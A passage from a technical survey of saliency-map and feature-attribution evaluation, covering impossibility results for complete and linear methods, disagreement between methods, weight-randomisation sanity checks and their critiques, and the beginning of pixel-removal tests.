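The gradient answers the small-change question. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP answer the division question. Occlusion answers the replacement question, but only for the replacement the user chose, such as a grey square. In the earlier example $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), the three questions have different correct answers. Some popular methods don't fit any of the questions exactly. LIME and RISE average over many replacements, and Grad-CAM averages gradients over locations before multiplying them by the activations, so its values are generally neither slopes nor shares.

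### One score, opposite behaviour

A single input is enough to show why the distinction matters. Let $x = 1$, let the baseline be 0, and compare two models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & x \le 0.5 \\ 3 - 2x & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The first function, $f$, rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second, $g$, rises to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 1. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the output minus the baseline output, so the only input, $x$, must get a score of 1 in both models. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 increases $f$ to 1.1 and decreases $g$ to 0.8.

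A score of zero can mislead in the same way. Let $h(x)$ equal $1 - x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $x$ after that. The input scores 0 because $h$ is 1 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, even though $h$ is identical to $f$ near $x = 1$.

These scores are correct answers to the division question. Here they are also correct answers to the replacement question if the replacement is the baseline, because setting $x$ to 0 lowers $f$ and $g$ by 1 and leaves $h$ unchanged. With several inputs, they can be wrong for the replacement question even with that replacement, as in the two-input example.

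### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in its final form in 2024, turned examples like these into a general result. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Write $\Phi_j$ for the score of input $j$ and $\mu$ for the baseline distribution, which is a single image for ordinary Integrated Gradients and usually the training data for SHAP. Completeness now means that the scores sum to the output minus the average output over $\mu$. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model:

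$$\Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j)$$

(In the axioms for Integrated Gradients, linearity applied to weighted sums of whole models.) For models of this form, the two conditions together require input $j$ to score exactly $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E} f_j(X_j)$. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions for reasonably smooth models, and so does the common version of SHAP that draws missing features independently. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME don't meet both.

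Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a map as a hypothesis test. A user picks an input, a range of width $\delta$ on either side of its current value, and two ways the model might behave within that range, such as rising or falling. The user sees only the scores and has to decide between the two, by any rule at all, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second. Both are for the worst case among all models that behave that way. The theorem is that

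$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, and always answering "falling" achieves 0 and 1, so no rule beats guessing.

The first assumption is that the input can vary continuously around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the range in question. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either behaviour inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

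The proof constructs a pair like $f$ and $g$ by taking any behaviour inside the range and continuing it outside with a straight line. Changing the line's slope changes the average output on the baseline and nothing else that matters, so some slope gives the input any desired score. The input can therefore score zero in both a rising model and a falling one, and a rule based only on scores must treat the two models alike.

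This worst-case result shows that completeness and linearity can't be what makes SHAP scores useful for this purpose. It does not show that the scores are useless on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any summary of a model will fail to separate some pair of models. Their new finding is that the pair can always differ in exactly the property the user wants to know.

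Two papers from 2026 misreport the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey conclude from it that disagreement among methods is unavoidable, but the theorem concerns what a user can infer from a method's scores and does not compare methods.

### Where the theorem doesn't apply

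If a model is known to be linear, we can work out its behaviour from the Integrated Gradients scores, because dividing an input's score by the difference between the input and its baseline gives that input's weight.

The gradient also avoids this problem when changes are very small. Any one differentiable model has some range, perhaps tiny, within which the slope correctly predicts whether the output responds. (Bilodeau and colleagues state this as if one range could work for every model, but in general it can't, because a function can be flat at $x$ and climb steeply just beyond it.) A complete and linear method has no such range. Its score for $g$ at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for predicting small changes, however tiny, because it depends on what the model does at 0.

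Restricting the models to simple curves doesn't help much. One example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline distribution has mean 0 and mean square 0.75. The slope is positive when $a > 0.5$, but the score is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only when $a > 4$. The slope and the score have opposite signs for about 31% of these models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate is above a quarter for a family of such examples.

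A cautionary case in their paper is a 2021 analysis of cancer trials, in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival in the trial. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it applies to features with more than a few possible values and an eligibility criterion is either in force or not. The inference is still unsafe, because the effects of a criterion that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can average out to zero.

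### Trained networks

Training in practice might produce only well-behaved models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs from CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output.

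This gave true answers to two questions: whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether varying the feature changes the output more than 80% of comparable variations do. They then checked how well the scores predicted these answers at 40 thresholds. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

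I find the tabular results more informative than the image results.

The image tests changed a single pixel, but a reader of a heatmap usually cares about a region. SHAP was also at a disadvantage in these tests because its approximation for images hides pixels in groups. The gradient should predict the effect of small changes well, so its failure on images suggests that single pixels barely affected the output. When the changes were much smaller, rounding errors left the output unchanged.

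### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits what a user can learn from scores, but a user who can run the model can also just change the input. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out what this costs when nothing is known about the model except a limit $L$ on how fast its output can change. Suppose the question is whether changing $p$ pixels, each by up to $\delta$, can raise the output by at least $\varepsilon$. The user tries $n$ random settings of those pixels and declares the model sensitive if the output ever rises. This never raises a false alarm, and they give the probability of detecting a sensitive model as

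$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

Their example is a watermark of ten pixels, with $L = 1$, a 5% change in each pixel and a 1% change in output. They estimate that 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the formula gives about 22,000. For one pixel it gives five runs, and for 20 pixels more than 200 million. These counts are too low if the output peaks where every pixel is at its limit, because fewer random settings then come close enough to the peak. In that case, ten pixels can take about 22 million runs.

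Most of that computation comes from searching every combination of changes without a hypothesis. Someone who already suspects that the network relies on the watermark can remove it from some images, paste it onto others and compare the outputs, which takes two runs per image. This answers the replacement question directly, and researchers use the same test to confirm that a network uses a spurious feature they have planted. A map is still useful for suggesting what to remove.

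### When two methods disagree

Most users meet the problem when two methods give different maps for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees counted methods as disagreeing if they gave different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them different signs. Nearly all said the raw numbers weren't comparable across methods.

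Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

Three stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair.

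One study applied six methods to tabular data, news text and photographs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. These two numbers aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the regions of hand-drawn segmentation maps, which usually divide a photograph into only a few parts, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels.

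On tabular data about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is probably because the gradient and SmoothGrad report slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by how far each input is from a reference. The split appeared even for logistic regression, whose class score is linear, so both kinds of ranking are exactly right. For example, if the weights are 3 and 1 and the inputs are 0.1 and 2, the first input has the larger slope, but the second contributes more to the score (2 compared with 0.3).

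Disagreement therefore doesn't show that either method is wrong. Sarpong and Commey propose checking a few things before drawing any conclusion:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as pixels or superpixels.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature.
3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps to measure its approximation error.
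4. Report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches.

Even then, both maps can be correct. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients and Shapley–Shubik use the same output, inputs and baseline, but divide the output differently between the inputs. Disagreement proves an error only when the two procedures are supposed to compute the same quantity.

Agreement between explanation methods also proves little. LIME and Kernel SHAP both hide regions and fit a linear model, so they can make the same mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much explanation methods disagree by training the model differently. This changes the model and may make it easier to explain, but the resulting agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

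Few practitioners had a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations that disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, compared with 7% for gradient times input. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third appealed to intuition, a criterion that favours plausible explanations. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreement in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving it and two used a measure such as faithfulness. One participant gave the better answer that the choice depends on whether one wants a comparison with a baseline or the model's immediate local behaviour.

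### Proposals from 2026

Sarpong and Commey turn their call for reporting assumptions into a checklist of ten items:

1. the model, its training and the output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the display transforms the scores
3. the baseline
4. the meaning of a missing feature
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. the axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty
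8. the result of a sanity check
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that could apply

This would make many published heatmaps reproducible and settle many apparent disagreements. But no item requires authors to state the conclusion they want readers to draw. Reports on $f$ and $g$ could list the same baseline, path and axioms, and a reader could still infer that raising $x$ raises the output of both. Sarpong and Commey warn against this reading elsewhere in the survey, noting that published papers have treated a score as the effect of raising a feature by one unit. Other papers have treated scores as facts about the world. A map of a chest scan can at best show what the classifier relied on, which may be unrelated to the cause of the disease.

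Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, which appeared at a conference in 2026, focus on which output to explain. "Why husky?", "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "why dog?" are different questions about the same photograph. Their taxonomy has two axes: whether the question names an alternative, and whether it concerns one class or a group. To answer a contrastive question, one applies an ordinary method to the difference between two class scores,

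$$S_{A,B} = S_A - S_B$$

and for a group one uses the sum of its scores. With the signed gradient or Integrated Gradients, the map of the difference is just the difference between the two maps, so evidence that raises both classes equally cancels out. This is easy to do and often closer to what a user wants to know. All three of the earlier questions still apply, because one can ask about small changes, division or replacement for $S_A - S_B$ as well.

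Their formula for comparing a class with the rest of its group needs care, though, because it subtracts the sum of the other classes' scores. If a wheel adds 1 to each of ten car classes, its score for "why sports car and not other cars?" is 1 − 9 = −8, although the wheel supports all ten classes equally. Subtracting the average would give 0.

Elisha and colleagues also propose four measures of faithfulness, one for each kind of question, all based on blacking out the highlighted pixels. On convolutional networks, the five methods they tested ranked in nearly the same order on all four measures, so the measures may not separate the questions as well as intended. Three of the four authors helped develop the method that came first.

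Caraker and colleagues address a different ambiguity, which is whether an explanation concerns one trained model or the models that a training procedure tends to produce. They proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Stable" means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, and "complete" means that it orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom. If two features carry nearly the same information, some retrained models rely more on one and some on the other. A fixed ranking that orders the two must be wrong about some of these models, so a faithful ranking has to either change with retraining or leave the two tied.

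The proof has been checked by computer, and the problem is common. Rankings were unstable on 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models reduces reversals to below 1% and ranks interchangeable features as tied. The theorem concerns rankings of features over a whole dataset, so it doesn't rule out a faithful heatmap of one network's decision. But it does mean that two networks trained on the same photographs can have different maps that are both correct, because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. An average over 25 networks describes the training procedure, so someone auditing a deployed network needs the map of that network.

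Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field should define what explanations are for before it produces more methods. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods and only 11% formally defined an objective. These percentages are approximate, because the researchers compared only 25 of the model's answers with a human's, and 88% of those matched. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

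Their own checklist requires a precise definition, a claim an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness suited to that claim, a concrete use, and an evaluation in that setting. Requiring a refutable claim fills the gap in Sarpong and Commey's list. "This region mattered" is hard to refute, but "replacing this region with background lowers the probability of 'dog' by at least 0.3" can be checked with one run of the model.

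One objection is that deep learning advanced through methods that worked long before anyone could explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that predictive accuracy gave those methods a clear measure of progress, which explanation methods lack. That is a little too strong for saliency maps, because researchers can plant a feature, confirm that the network uses it and check whether the map highlights it. But such a test measures progress only on the question it was designed for.

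## Checking that the map depends on the trained model

If a saliency map explains a trained network, it should look different when the network has learned something else. An edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness, can't meet this condition because it doesn't use a network. Yet its output for a photograph of a bird looks much like some published saliency maps of the same bird. Since people can't reliably tell the two apart by eye, Adebayo and colleagues proposed damaging the network and checking whether the map changes.

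### The two tests

The first test randomises the weights:

1. Compute the map for an image and a class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards one layer at a time, leaving the layers above random, until the whole network is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

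In a variant, only one layer at a time is random and all the others keep their trained weights.

The second test compares a normally trained network's maps on test images with those of a new network of the same design, trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. The new network is trained until it fits more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It has then memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images.

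Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and on small networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing. They ran the second test on the small networks only. They used four measures of similarity: the rank correlation of the pixel scores; the same correlation after dropping the signs; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two maps window by window; and a measure based on the directions of edges. For reference, they also compared real maps with random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

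| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered patches |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stayed, signs scrambled | Signs changed, digit still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changed | Changed somewhat, but still covered most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also barely changed when the weights were random.

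Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test only for the later layers. Adebayo and colleagues reported that its maps did not change even when every layer was random, but Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. When Sixt and colleagues ran the test on VGG-16, the map stayed the same when the last layer was random, and nearly the same when some convolutional layers were random too. This failure is still serious because the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

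Grad-CAM also passes less clearly than it appears to in the table. Its maps on Inception stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high whatever the network does.

### When the photograph shows through

The bird was still recognisable in the Integrated Gradients map after several blocks of Inception had random weights. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

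Multiplying the gradient by the input causes this. Take four pixels from a digit, (0, 5, 5, 0), and two unrelated gradients, (0.4, −1.2, 0.8, −0.3) and (−0.9, 0.7, −1.1, 0.5). The products are (0, −6, 4, 0) and (0, 3.5, −5.5, 0). Both non-zero scores change sign between the two maps, but the same two pixels stand out in each.

Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that the verdict on Integrated Gradients came from dropping the signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that the method passes when the comparison uses signed maps. Nobody disputes the measurements, since Adebayo and colleagues had reported the signed correlations themselves. Which comparison matters depends on what the user looks at. Someone who publishes a map of absolute values has removed most of what depended on the network. Drawing the signs in two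 colours helps, but a viewer may still recognise the digit and conclude that the map makes sense.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication by comparing ordinary Integrated Gradients with a version that only averages the gradients along the path. On Inception with random weights, the SSIM for the version without the multiplier was about half that of the ordinary version, and its maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. They recommend computing both versions to see how much of a map comes from the photograph. The version without the multiplier no longer satisfies completeness, so it can be used to check the ordinary map but not to replace it.

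Both versions passed on text, although the same formula can fail on photographs. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then randomised it, the median similarity between the new maps and the originals fell to about zero. The results can differ because each word enters BERT as a vector of hundreds of numbers, and the method adds up their scores to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in this sum, so little of the input's own pattern remains.

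### How random filters draw edges

A photograph can also show through without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed an untrained network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU at every position, and an output $S$ that adds up all the responses. The gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+p,\,j+q}\; w_{pq}$$

where $w$ holds the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 where a ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The image affects the gradient only through which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, and so is the gradient. At an edge the pattern can change.

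For example, suppose a one-dimensional image has pixels 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and each response is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - x_{i+1})$, with weights chosen arbitrarily. Only the third response is zero, because 2 − 3 is negative. The gradients of the summed responses with respect to the second to fifth pixels are 1, −1, 2 and 1. Across these pixels, the map is flat except on either side of the step in brightness, so it marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing.

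Every response in this network enters the output with a weight of +1. In a network with many filters and random output weights, positive and negative signals cancel, and the plain gradient turns into noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so they cannot cancel the positive ones.

### Guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out the consequences for a network with one layer of random filters and random output weights. For a single image patch $y$, the signal that reaches the pixels is proportional to

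$$\sum_i h(V_i)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\; w_i$$

where $w_i$ is a filter and $V_i$ is its weight in the chosen class score. The plain gradient uses $h(V) = V$, and guided backpropagation uses $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$.

If we picture the filters as arrows pointing in all directions and the patch as another arrow, the ReLU keeps only the filters that point to the patch's side. If these all have positive weights, their sideways components cancel and their sum points along the patch. Repeating this for every patch approximately rebuilds the photograph. If the weights are positive and negative equally often, as with the plain gradient, only noise remains. Choosing another class changes which filters have positive weights, but any large random selection of filters gives roughly the same sum, so the map hardly depends on the class.

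Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 by 3 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1 on a colour image, which is a realistic number. The deconvolutional network gives noise in this setting, but with max pooling it behaves almost like guided backpropagation, which explains why it depended on the switches.

In a trained network the filters no longer point in all directions, so the recovery is only partial, but the map is still insensitive to class. When Nie and colleagues tested VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly with the class score they chose, but guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for every choice. They concluded that such maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which covers only random weights.

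### Why positive relevance loses the later layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0 fails in a different way. At each layer it multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose two neurons pass their relevance down to two others according to

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column means that the first neuron gives 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. Each column sums to 1, so the total stays the same. Now start once with all the relevance on a "cat" neuron, (1, 0), and once with all of it on a "dog" neuron, (0, 1), and apply the same matrix repeatedly:

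| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.09 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.002 |

After five layers, the explanation of "cat" is practically the explanation of "dog".

Sixt and colleagues proved a general version. If a sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit that has no zero columns and no two columns at right angles, the product of the matrices approaches the form $c\,\gamma^\top$. Applied to any vector $v$, this gives

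$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma \cdot v)\, c$$

The result always points along $c$, and the later layers can change only its length. Software usually rescales a map before drawing it, which removes that difference. The theorem describes a limit, but in the paper's simulations the result converged exponentially fast.

Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also preserves the total, but the difference between the two results grows from 2 after one layer to 32 after five. The classes remain distinguishable, but the scores grow very large. This may be related to the noisy maps that Sixt and colleagues got from LRP settings with large α and β, which did not converge.

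To test whether relevance vectors converge in real networks, they started with two random vectors at the top of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, passed both down, and measured the cosine similarity between the results. It reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules, including LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, which the theorem doesn't cover. The exceptions were LRP's basic rule, which amounts to gradient times input, and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and it also converged when they removed this feature. On VGG-16, the LRP maps with α = 1 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

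A popular remedy uses the basic rule in the top fully connected layers and a positive rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the map then changes when the weights are random, but Sixt and colleagues found that the top layers mainly made coarse regions brighter or dimmer and couldn't alter the detail within them. They also argued that few people had noticed the problem because the standard test images usually contain one object each, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

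### What the modified maps do show

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives a common explanation for guided backpropagation and positive LRP. Both methods remove negative terms as they pass a signal backwards through the network, and each removal aligns the signal more closely with the activations of the layer below. Over many layers, the signal comes to resemble the input. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity between map and image rose as more layers used the modified rules, and it rose further with random weights than with trained ones.

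In their view, these maps show which parts of the input pass through the network, not how much each pixel mattered. Their pictures support this. With random weights, the maps of a bird show the whole scene. With trained weights, the leaves and branches fade and the bird's outline remains, so the maps depend on training to some extent. But a bird's outline could fit many species, so such a map poorly explains why the network chose one of them.

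A saliency map can be given back to the network as if it were an image. Zheng and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 that had 92.47% accuracy and found that the original prediction was more likely to be right when the map alone produced a similar response. The map may therefore help detect errors, even if it doesn't explain them.

They also dispute Sixt and colleagues' convergence account, because deleting most of the weights in the upper layers, instead of randomising them, removed much of the maps' content. This result probably doesn't contradict that account, and the two accounts may well describe the same failure. The theorem excludes zero columns and columns at right angles, which mass deletion easily produces. For convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues also expected convergence to be mostly local, so cutting connections could still blank out whole regions of the map.

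### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the images used in the original tests. A random network may respond to the digit in an MNIST image because the image contains nothing else, while a trained network should respond to it because the digit determines the label. The two networks' maps then look alike even if the saliency method is faithful. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

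They built tasks on which the two maps ought to differ:

- One network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- Two networks saw digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One had to name the addition and the other the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy.
- A ResNet-18 saw pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to name the one from a fixed group of five classes. It reached about 77%.

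On all of these, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these tests to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. They suggested that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

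Their examples show that guided backpropagation depends on training, but not that it depends on the last layer. A network with no baboon class can learn to suppress its response to baboons in its middle layers, and guided backpropagation would reflect this because its map depends on which ReLUs are off. The results of Nie and colleagues and of Sixt and colleagues suggest that the map often couldn't distinguish "espresso" from "banana" when both are in the picture.

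### Noise gets the best score

The original test treats a larger change as better, which creates a problem that Binder and colleagues traced to the similarity measure. Let $A$ and $B$ be patches from the same place in two maps. SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the patches' average scores, and the other is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the two patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero and this factor is close to zero. A "method" that ignores the network and returns fresh random noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Adebayo and colleagues' own reference values point the same way, since the comparisons with noise were the ones that gave zero. Gradients in deep networks behave partly like noise, so some of their good performance may come from this and not from faithfulness.

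The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues describe three reasons:

- If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can either. A faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after.
- In networks with skip connections, the signal can bypass a random layer. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones.
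- Strongly active neurons tend to stay influential. Take two groups of equal size, one at least ten times as active as the other, and give both random weights centred on zero. When the strong group pushes the next neuron up, the weak group pushes it up even more in at most about 3% of draws.

A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure after randomisation, and a method whose maps change more than another's isn't necessarily better. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation changes a map, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. Tests that remove highlighted pixels rank the methods quite differently, with guided backpropagation ahead of the plain gradient. Zheng and colleagues doubt the third reason, because starting from the weakest tenth of the active neurons in a high layer gave almost the same maps as starting from the strongest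 tenth.

None of this answers the objection that guided backpropagation and positive LRP return nearly the same map for two classes, because that comparison uses one trained network and no random weights.

### Repairs to the methods and to the test

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) introduces a method that computes gradient times input for every class and compares the classes' scores at each pixel. The map for the chosen class keeps a positive score only if it is the highest at that pixel, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. Every other pixel is set to zero. On VGG-19, the map went almost blank as soon as the top layer was randomized.

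Chance alone would produce this blank map. If the scores are random and there are 1,000 classes, the chosen class has the highest or lowest score for only about two pixels in a thousand. (Gupta and Arora's estimate of one in a thousand counts only the highest.) The blank map shows that the classes no longer differ systematically, but it provides little evidence that the map of the trained network is accurate. The competition may still be useful because it removes pixels that support another class more strongly. Gupta and Arora asked for subtler tests that damage the network less.

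*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) modifies the test to reduce the effect of noise in the maps. Its Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This made gradient methods appear much less sensitive to randomisation, while the results for guided backpropagation and positive LRP barely changed. However, the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So either noise explains only a small part of the original differences, or the averaging removes only a small part of the noise.

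Their Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. With $e$ as the original map and $\hat e$ as the map from a completely random network, the result is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A faithful method should give a positive value, assuming that a random network's explanation is more disordered than a trained network's. Pure noise scores about zero, which fixes the main fault of the original test. Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods, and none was consistently best.

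The new measure doesn't account for where the scores are, so a map that moved from a dog's head to an empty corner could still get a value of zero. Gupta and Arora's maps pass the original test but would fail this one. They would get a negative value because a blank map has almost no entropy.

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) gives a recent example of the confusion this can cause. It reports values at or near zero for Grad-CAM on the original test and both revisions, and concludes that these measures don't suit Grad-CAM. It also treats lower values as better on all three, although Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to raise the entropy. Anyone comparing published scores should check whether higher or lower values count as better.

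### Running the test

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists full, layer-by-layer, top-down and bottom-up randomisation as common forms of the test. Quantus, an open-source library, includes several of them. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used the test on a masking method in three modes. The maps lost their structure as soon as one layer was randomised, whether the test started from the top or the bottom.

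A version that takes the objections into account could look like this:

1. Choose images that contain two objects the network can recognise, and compute a signed map for each class with the trained network. The maps should differ. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses a similar comparison between two classes, with SSIM, on remote-sensing images.
2. Randomise the whole network several times and check that the class scores really change. To find out which layers the map depends on, work from the bottom up as well.
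3. Divide each map by the square root of its mean squared score instead of stretching it between its minimum and maximum.
4. Measure similarity with and without signs. If the method multiplies by the input, repeat the test without the multiplication.
5. Put an edge detector and random noise through the same procedure. The edge detector's output should not change at all, and the noise should change completely.
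6. Compare the trained network's maps for slightly noisy copies of one image. If these already differ widely, a large change after randomisation means little.

If randomising some of the network's layers changes the class scores but not the map, the map can't explain what those layers contributed. If they include the last layer, the map is unsuitable for explaining why the network preferred one class to another, or for finding faults in that choice. It may still show what the early layers respond to. An unchanged map is weaker evidence of a problem when the image has a single centred object, because a faithful map might also have stayed on the object.

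A map that passes depends on the weights, but it can still misrepresent how the network uses the image. For example, reversing the sign of every gradient would give a map that reacts to randomisation just as strongly but shows each pixel's effect in the wrong direction. Grad-CAM passed the original tests, but it highlighted animals in a part of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use.

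## Removing highlighted pixels and measuring the effect

If a map correctly identifies which pixels mattered, removing the pixels it ranks highest should lower the class score more than removing others. A gradient map with every sign reversed passes the randomisation tests but fails this test, because it ranks the most helpful pixels last.

Bach and colleagues checked LRP this way on black-and-white digits. They flipped the most relevant pixels from black to white, or the reverse, and recorded the score, which gave the test its name: pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, which appeared in a journal in 2017, extended the test to colour photographs:

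1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked square with random colours and record the class score.
3. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier squares replaced, until 100 squares (15.7% of the image) have gone.
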